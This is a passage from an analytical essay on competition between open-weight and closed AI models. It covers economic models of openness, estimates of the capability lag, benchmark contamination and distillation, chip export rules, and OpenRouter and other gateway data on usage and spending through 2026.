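Customers can also make an open model more useful. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter hosted by Microsoft, argues that open weights let companies adapt models to their own needs and keep the value they create. In the example, suppose the buyer values the open model at 7 but can raise that to 8.5 by fine-tuning it on company records. If the fine-tuning costs less than 0.3, the buyer now prefers the open model. It may still be weaker in general but better at this buyer's work,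 so it would be a serious rival by Amodei's own test. The advantage is smaller if the closed developer sells fine-tuning too.

An open model can also affect competition without attracting any customers. An open model with a value of 9 and a price of 1.2 offers the buyer a surplus of 7.8. The seller of the best closed model can match that surplus by cutting its price from 5 to 4.2. If it does and the buyer stays, the open model's share of use is zero, but the buyer is 0.8 better off because the open model exists. This is the argument from a credible alternative, which holds that a good substitute restrains established companies even if few people switch to it.

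The buyer's threat to switch is believable only if the alternative is good enough. An open model that the buyer values at 7 offers a surplus of only 5.8, so the closed seller can ignore it. High switching costs weaken the threat in the same way. A cheap closed rival could also force the price down, as long as buyers trusted it to stay cheap.

### A formal model of openness and competition

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses competition between two developers whose underlying models are equally capable. Its mathematical model therefore leaves out differences in capability, which Amodei considers decisive.

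In the first of two periods, an established developer sells its model to a customer that adapts it into an application, as the coding tool Cursor does with several companies' models. In the second, a new developer offers a competing model at a low fee. The established developer starts by choosing a high or low fee and a degree of openness. Openness means everything that makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, so even a closed model can be somewhat open.

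The customer decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better application, which people use more. The customer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee w. Adaptation costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η is openness and c sets the general level of cost. The customer's most profitable effort is

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c,

so it does more adaptation when the model is more open or the fee is lower.

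The first period affects the second in two ways. The customer gains experience that makes the established developer's models cheaper to keep adapting, and k measures the strength of this learning. But the established developer's openness also produces public tools and knowledge that make the new rival's model cheaper to adapt. When both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the customer stays with the established developer if the customer's experience is worth at least as much as the help that openness has given the rival. This condition is kQ ≥ η, with both Q and η taken from the first period.

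The established developer therefore has three strategies to compare. Under "harvest", it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the customer will leave. Under "defend", it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the customer. Under "dominate", it charges the low fee, which encourages so much early use that the developer can keep the customer with a fairly open model.

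The table uses Xu and colleagues' formulas with the values from one of their illustrations, where θ is 5, c is 1, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5.

| Strategy | Fee in first period | Openness in first period | Customer in second period | Most profitable when k is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Leaves | Below 0.19 |
| Defend | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays | 0.19 to 0.24 |
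| Dominate | 0.5 | 1.14 to just under 1.5 | Stays | 0.24 to 0.27 |

As learning becomes stronger, openness drops sharply and then rises. A developer may therefore open its model either because it doesn't expect to keep its customers or because it is confident that it will keep them.

Xu and colleagues also ask what happens if a law requires full openness. A developer that would have chosen "harvest" changes nothing. If it would have chosen "defend", the fee stays the same and adaptation becomes easier, so total welfare (the three companies' profits plus the benefit to users) rises. But a developer that would have chosen "dominate" can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee at first and raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5.

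That increase can outweigh the benefits of openness, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. When k is 0.26 in the same illustration, the mandate reduces adaptation in the first period from 5.4 to 3.1 and raises it in the second from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare falls by about 3%. But the trap occurs only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267, and at 0.25 the mandate still increases welfare. The trap can also disappear if the customer can use its experience with the rival's model. The result suggests that companies may respond to a mandate by changing their prices, but it isn't a general case against requiring openness.

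In this model, openness affects fees, adaptation and the choice of supplier even though the developers are equally capable, which contradicts the strong reading. The model also includes a credible alternative, the rival. Under "defend" and "dominate" the customer never leaves, but the rival's presence still forces the established developer to charge the low fee in the second period. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions, because Xu and colleagues fix the rival's fee at the low level and consider only cases in which the established developer can't keep the customer at the high fee. The rival would have the same effect if its weights were closed.

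More importantly, the analysis leaves out customers who run the model themselves and other companies that host it. So it doesn't cover how far competition between hosts lowers prices, which is the main effect of release in the worked example. It does treat disclosure as irreversible, which makes disclosure a believable commitment to stay at least that open.

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines how developers decide how open to make their models when a regulator sets the standard for open source. Developers respond strategically in this case too, and some may prefer a partly open model that falls short of the standard.

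### What the evidence would look like

The strong reading and the view that release lowers the strength a model needs lead to different predictions.

| | If release makes no competitive difference | If release lowers the strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Equally strong models win similar use, open or closed | Open models win use at a lower strength, mainly where the best model adds little |
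| Prices | A model's price doesn't change because its weights come out | The price falls as hosts compete, and closed rivals cut prices where the open model is close |
| Profits | A strong closed rival hurts established companies as much as an open one | An open rival hurts them more, and more of the profit from running it goes to hosts and chip owners |

The weak reading predicts only that models far behind the best will have little effect on any of these, so it is compatible with the right-hand column.

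Usage alone can't show whether a model's strength matters more than its release. Low use of open models could mean that release is unimportant, or that closed sellers cut their prices to keep customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, found that large price differences did not fully shift demand and that closed sellers kept their pricing power for critical work. That fits the right-hand column if open models weren't yet good enough for that work, but it would also fit the left-hand column.

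Falling prices are also ambiguous evidence that releasing weights matters, because better chips and software could cause much of the fall on their own. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of models as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Amodei also expects any given level of capability to get cheaper, while the price of the best models stays roughly the same. Tracking the price of one model before and after its release, or comparing open and closed models of equal strength, would be more informative.

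Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared how financial markets moved around 23 open-weight and 24 closed model releases from late 2022 to 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points from 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after it, and rose by about as much around an open one. Whether the weights were open mattered more to these changes in yields than the model's performance or its distance from the frontier.

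This is still weak evidence against the strong reading. Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they don't show whether AI companies expect to lose customers or cut prices. The sample is small, and the method assumes release dates were unrelated to other news that moved the bond market. Björkegren also looked at the shares of American technology companies, where competition should have a more direct effect, but those results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

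## How far do open-weight models trail the best closed ones?

The strongest models are closed, so market evidence about openness means little without an estimate of how much weaker open-weight models are. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to eight months, depending on the method and the task.

### Turning scores into months

Test scores have no natural unit, so researchers usually convert a difference in scores into time. They measure how long before an open-weight model's release a closed model first scored at least as high, as in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). For example, GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model in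 June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When closed models are improving quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

This method measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over this whole cycle. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's September report repeats this figure, so it isn't a new measurement for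 the autumn.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better." Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The two scores' margins of error overlap, so the 5% rule could count K2.6 as having caught up.

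Another of Epoch's results suggests that four months is a low estimate and six is more realistic. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close.

Using data from METR, a non-profit, Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and similar extrapolations have failed.

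In June, Dborin showed in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that the trend on the Artificial Analysis index implied open models would catch up with closed ones by that date. Dborin also found that the lag across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

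At the start of September, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open models the next four. Mozilla put the best open model three points below the leader. Ranks and the gaps between models on a single day depend heavily on who has released something recently.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Estimates from 2024 put open-weight models up to a year behind the best closed ones. In yaroslavvb's analysis, the lag on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, just before DeepSeek released R1. Compared with that, the 3.4-month lag in June 2026 would be a large improvement.

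Epoch's figures don't show the same trend. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, slightly less than the four months it found for early 2026. Epoch and Artificial Analysis use different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. Artificial Analysis also scores old models on tests chosen to be hard for today's, so the models of 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is partly noise. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against judging several years of progress by one fixed set of tests.

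Cloutier and colleagues point to a change that matters more for competition. They write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Open models can stay five months behind and still become good enough for jobs they couldn't do before.

### Level on some tasks, behind on others

When K3 came out in July 2026, it immediately ranked first in a comparison of web-interface coding in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote the code. Mozilla reports that it led in six of the seven categories. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8. K3 trailed by more on FrontierSWE, a test of real software-engineering problems, scoring 81.2 against 86.6 for Fable 5.

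The best closed model has a clearer lead in expert knowledge work. GDPval-AA tests models on professional assignments and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1668 and Fable 5 at 1760. On the usual Elo scale, a 92-point gap means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. But K3 scored higher than two other closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 (1600) and GPT-5.5 (1494), and it ranked first on a test of automating business workflows.

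The difference is larger for long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%, according to Mozilla. That comparison doesn't include K3, and companies that sell models ran most of the tests Mozilla collected. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

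Government laboratories have studied cybersecurity most closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured lags of six to ten months.

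K3 got further but still trailed the leading American models. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The models were also tested on 41 software flaws, where the most serious result is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

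The lag seems longer on tasks that require many steps in a row, although the British institute treats its network results as weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks. The institute also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep to a long plan.

### Do public tests flatter open models?

Developers know what is in a public test and can train their models to do well on it, deliberately or not. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too small.

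The measured gap depends on which tests are used, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

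CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, both chosen to fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI then rescaled ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

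CAISI found a similar discrepancy for GLM-5.2. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. The detailed scores, in per cent, suggest that private tests explain only part of the discrepancy.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
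|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (SMT 2025) | Yes | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Building attacks on a browser engine (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

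GLM-5.2 is only slightly behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but far behind on the private one, as we would expect if Zhipu had trained for the public test. But GLM-5.2 is also far behind on the two public hacking tests, and Opus 4.8, a closed model, shows a similar pattern on the software tests, beating GPT-5.5 on the public one and losing to it by 17 points on the private one. The maths and science tests are too easy to separate these models. Nearly all the models score above 90% on them, so a list made up mostly of such tests would make any two good models look equal.

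The same caution applies to developers' own results for later models. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which it beat Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi argues that K3 does better on tests than in practical use and that, allowing for this, it was no better than expected for a model of its size. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch index that combines several tests and found GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

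Some choices by outside testers put open models at a disadvantage. The British institute thinks it slightly underestimated them because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one. CAISI tested the closed models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers get versions that block more requests, so the practical difference in security work may be smaller for them than the scores suggest.

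The real gap is probably wider than Epoch's estimate because of unreleased models. Epoch can only score models with enough public test results, and leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models, for safety or business reasons. Open developers may be holding models back too, but the leading closed companies have more computing power to build them. Unreleased models hardly affect what customers choose, since nobody can buy them. They matter more for forecasts, because a closed company can respond to a strong open release by releasing a model it has already trained.

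### Can open developers catch up by copying?

The gap exists because the companies with the most resources keep their best models closed, while most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies with fewer advanced chips. Publishing the weights doesn't make a model weaker. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on what Chinese developers can do with less computing power. CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones rather than closed models with open ones.

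Distillation is one way for open-weight developers to close the gap. A developer writes or collects many prompts, sends them to a stronger model and saves the replies. It discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code or checking the answers, and trains its own model to produce replies like the rest. This saves computation because the weaker model doesn't have to discover good solutions by trial and error. Distillation works through an ordinary API, so keeping the weights private doesn't prevent it, although the stronger model's owner can make it harder by banning accounts, limiting use and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning.

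In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. The accusation is contested, and even a complete record of the requests wouldn't show how much a model had gained from them. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or better. Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with these companies and wants the government to act against distillation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved.

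Distillation can be expected to work less well for long tasks. A short answer can be copied from a single exchange, but a task that takes hours involves hundreds of decisions, each depending on the last. The copying model learns from situations the stronger model got into, and its own mistakes may lead to situations those examples don't cover. Small differences in accuracy also add up. If one model gets each step right 99.8% of the time and another 99%, and neither can recover from an error, the first will complete a 200-step task 67% of the time and the second 13%.

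K3's results fit this pattern, since it was nearly level on many short tests but far behind in the simulated network attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. But any slightly weaker model would show the same pattern, even without distillation. Closed companies may also have trained their models more on security work. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert says Zhipu keeps pace because of its skill and experience, and the company has been releasing language models since 2021.

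### Computing power and the November chip rule

Epoch's estimates suggest that Chinese developers need less computation to train comparable models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are roughly right, and if CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. Distillation could account for some of that reduction, and better training methods for the rest.

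Matching an old model cheaply is easier than overtaking a new one, because closed companies can use the same improved methods with more chips. For this reason, Amodei thinks China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and he wants tighter controls on those chips.

The American government has since tightened those controls. Chinese laboratories could previously use Nvidia's chips by renting time in overseas data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for their advanced chips. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major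 releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely.

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the newest model is three months old on average, and with one a year, six months. If Moonshot were the only company releasing strong open models, going from the first schedule to the second would add about three months to the average lag. Other companies' releases would fill some of the gaps between Moonshot's, but Zhipu and DeepSeek are subject to the same rule. American developers aren't, but their newest open model, Ergo, was almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

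## Which models do users choose when both are on offer?

A customer of a gateway such as OpenRouter can switch between open-weight and closed models by changing a line of code. In 2025 customers sent most of their tokens to closed models. By late 2026 most tokens went to open-weight models, although customers still spent more money on closed ones. Open-weight models were several months behind the best closed ones in both years, so the capability gap alone can't explain the change.

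### Closed models' lead in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied daily OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. On average, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

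Nagle and Yue then asked whether prices and test scores could account for the low use of open models. They took each model's total use in July 2025 and fitted the equation

log(tokens) = a + b₁ log(price) + b₂ (test scores) + b₃ (open) + error.

Here b₃ measures the difference in use between open and closed models with the same price and scores. Estimates of b₃ ranged from −1.0 to −2.1. Because the equation uses logarithms, an estimate of −1.0 means that an open model gets e^−1.0, or 0.37, times as much use as a similar closed model, which is 63% less. An estimate of −2.1 means 88% less. Not every version of the equation gave a statistically significant result. The equation leaves out reputation, reliability and the software that developers have built around a model, and closed models may have been ahead on all of these.

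Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on GPQA (75% against 67%) and cost less ($0.18 per million tokens against $2.00). Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons. Customers may have tuned their prompts to one model, may want a large supplier they can hold legally responsible, or may not know that a better model has come out. Some organisations told Nagle and Yue they feared that using an open model would expose their data to competitors, which is a misunderstanding. Nagle and Yue can't separate these reasons with the data they have.

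*State of AI*, the 2025 study by OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, suggests another reason. Customers tend to stay with the first model that can do a job they previously couldn't automate, and in 2025 that model was usually closed. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among those who started later.

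### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they matched every closed model in use with an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a given test, if there was one. They then recalculated the bill as if all of the closed model's tokens had gone to the open one. When several open models qualified, they chose the highest-scoring, the cheapest or the best value, repeating the calculation for each of these rules and each of four tests. The saving was between 57% and 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%. Applying the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025 gave a saving of $24.8 billion.

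This calculation assumes that a model with a higher score on one test would do all of a customer's work at least as well. That is a strong assumption, especially since open models tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. Nagle and Yue accept that they couldn't observe everything buyers care about, and they describe the $24.8 billion total as the value buyers implicitly placed on those unobserved factors. On that interpretation, some of the money bought real advantages and some was wasted, in unknown proportions.

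The recalculated bills are also uncertain. They use the old model's token count for the new model, but some models write much longer answers than others. They use the lowest price that any host charged for the open model, even though the cheapest host may be slow or less accurate. They leave out the discount for resending text that a model has recently processed, so they probably overstate what some customers were paying for closed models. They also hold all prices fixed, whereas closed sellers would probably cut their prices before losing most of their revenue.

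The estimate of the market's size is an even bigger problem. It comes from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue treated Menlo's figure of $8.6 billion as spending in the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth, which implies that customers would spend three times as much in the second half. Demirer and colleagues, citing the same survey, say spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle, which seems more like an annual rate. If so, the market would be $8.4 billion a year, and 70.6% of that is only about $5.9 billion. Nagle and Yue's two other methods produced larger estimates of the market, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, so the exact total deserves little weight.

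More importantly, Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could have made some of the savings without open weights, by switching to cheaper closed models. They also estimated what would have happened if open models hadn't existed and everyone using them had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by just 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion across the market. The increase is small partly because few people used open models, and partly because closed developers already sold cheap models.

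### How strongly does use respond to price?

Customers may not have cared much about price, even if open models were much cheaper. *State of AI* seems to support this. It plots each model's use against its price per token and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use.

But this compares different models, and better models usually cost more. Suppose one model costs $4 per million tokens and a weaker one costs $0.40, and customers buy 100 billion tokens of each. A line through these two points is flat because the stronger model's quality makes people willing to pay ten times as much. Halving either model's price might still double its use. In the study's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much as the small open model Qwen 2 7B and got roughly 9,000 times the use, but that doesn't mean Alibaba could attract more customers to Qwen by raising its price.

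To measure demand, a researcher has to see how use changes when the price changes and the product stays the same. Demirer and colleagues came closer to this by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. The table gives the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price, for each kind of comparison.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Extra use at a 10% lower price |
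|---|---|---|
| Different models, without allowing for quality (*State of AI*) | −0.05 to −0.07 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| Different models and hosts on the same day, allowing for speed, delay and maximum text length (Demirer and colleagues) | −0.55 | 6% |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | −1.08 | 12% |
| Hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | −1.11 | 12% |

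Holding the model fixed roughly doubles the estimated response to price, as we would expect if differences in quality were masking the effect of price. The last two rows describe the choice between hosts of the same open model, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those choices automatically, partly on price. We therefore can't use these rows to estimate how many customers would leave a closed model for a cheaper open one.

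Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of the other leading models, including DeepSeek's, hardly changed. At that time, Claude's customers apparently didn't see open models as close substitutes. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, which both sell access to open and closed models.

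### Open-weight models overtake

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, 25 times as many as the platform processed in the previous year. Open-weight models' share of the platform's tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Two other gateways recorded the same change from lower starting points.

| Gateway | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
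|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% in early December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 | Just over a quarter in late 2026 |
| Vercel | 11% in April 2026, 29% in June, 56% in August | Just under 4% in June, 14% in August |
| Databricks | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November | No comparable figure |

Vercel is a cloud company that runs websites and applications for developers. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) provides the April and June figures, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports the August token share.

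The three gateways measure different things. OpenRouter counts all the text that models receive and generate on its platform, and its rankings include free models, which add to the token share but not to spending. Its spending figures are what customers paid.

In its June figures, Vercel sorted tokens by the company that served them and counted them as open-weight only if they came from one of four developers that host their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. Tokens from Moonshot's Kimi on another host, or from Alibaba's Qwen on any host, didn't count as open-weight, so the true share was higher than 29%. Vercel also calculates spending from list prices, because it doesn't know what customers with their own contracts pay.

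The Databricks index covers thousands of businesses that use its gateway. Its split between open and closed models includes only the models that Databricks hosts itself. Its charts for individual developers also include requests that the gateway passes on to outside providers, for example when a company has its own contract with Anthropic. If customers buy closed models through outside providers more often than open ones, the 30.9% figure overstates the open share of everything they use. Dividing the spending figures in one set of charts by the token shares in the other would also be a mistake, because the two sets cover different traffic.

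### What the shares imply about prices

On Vercel's gateway in August, closed-model tokens cost about eight times as much on average as open-weight ones. Open-weight models accounted for 14% of spending and 56% of tokens, so their tokens cost 0.25 times the overall average (14/56). Closed models accounted for 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, so their tokens cost 1.95 times the overall average (86/44).

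The same arithmetic gives a ratio of six for Nagle and Yue's data from summer 2025, and about ten both for Vercel in June 2026 and for OpenRouter in late November. These ratios reflect differences in the work customers bought as well as in the models. On OpenRouter, the average output token costs 28 times as much as an input token that the host has stored from an earlier request. If customers use open models mainly to reread long files and closed models to write more, the ratio will be high even if list prices are closer. The number of tokens each model needs to finish a job also matters.

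Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter grew along with their share of tokens. They had about 4% of revenue in summer 2025, by Nagle and Yue's estimate from list prices, and a little over a quarter of spending in late 2026. The change was larger in programming. *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (Zhang, 2026), an article about OpenRouter's study on the Chinese technology site ifanr, reports that Anthropic's share of programming spending fell from 76% in January 2026 to 39% in November. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek together took 34% in November, up from 4% a year earlier.

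Customers used closed models more than ever even as those models lost share, because the whole market was growing very quickly. Weekly use of closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. In late November 2026 the platform processed 250 trillion tokens a week. Closed models' 22% share was 55 trillion, about 15 times as much as they had processed a year earlier. Total spending rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models still had nearly three-quarters of it at the end, so spending on them must have grown at least sixfold.

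### Did automated agents cause the change?

An agent is a program that gives a model a goal and calls it repeatedly, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line, until the task is finished. OpenRouter uses seven signals, including how often a customer's key uses tools and how quickly one request follows another, to estimate which keys belong to agents. The keys it classed as agents sent 19% of tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. A person may still be supervising a key that behaves like an agent.

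Agents use far more tokens than people do, because they send the earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. Agents made only 21% of all requests in November. Token share is therefore a much better measure of which models agents use than of how many customers or requests each kind of model gets.

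The growth of agents could in principle explain the whole rise in the open-weight share, from 31% to 78%, without anyone switching models. For that to be true, agents would have had to send about 94% of their tokens to open-weight models all year, and everyone else about 16%.

Agents are very unlikely to have been using almost only open models in early January, because they were paying more than people were. Agents paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens and people paid $0.82, while the open models in Nagle and Yue's data had averaged $0.23 the summer before. By early November, agents were paying $0.12 and people $0.41. Some of that drop came from cheaper rereading of stored text, but agents must also have moved to open-weight models in large numbers during the year.

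OpenRouter's explanation is that only a few developers had models good enough for this kind of work in January and February, and open-weight models then caught up. The work that open-weight models do has changed. According to *State of AI*, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models in 2025. In October and November 2026, one DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, processed 33% of the tokens customers used for writing software. Agents could not have switched to these models, however cheap, unless the models could do the work.

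Once a model is good enough, though, price matters far more to an agent than to a person. An agent's conversation averages 112 turns at 86,200 tokens a turn, or nearly 10 million tokens in total. Zhang reports that customers paid about $0.02 per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 and $0.59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, after discounts. At those rates, the agent's conversation costs about $0.19 with Flash and $5.70 with Opus. A person's six-turn conversation uses about 21,000 tokens and costs little more than a cent even with Opus. Someone who has a few such conversations a day has no reason to accept a weaker model to save money, but a company running thousands of agents does.

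Customers' choices affected the average price on OpenRouter more than new, cheaper models did. The average fell by 84% between early January and late November, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million paid tokens. OpenRouter used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each cause contributed, averaging its effect over every order in which the causes could have changed. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a news report from the technology desk of the Chinese site Phoenix, reuse of stored text accounted for 33 points of the fall, the move to open-weight models for 28, a larger proportion of input tokens for 16, and new models with lower launch prices for 3.

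### Do the strongest models still win?

Measured by tokens, most of the strongest models get little use. Of the ten highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index, only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had more than 1% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. If customers simply chose the best model available, the way Amodei described reacting to a new rival, the strongest models would have had most of the tokens.

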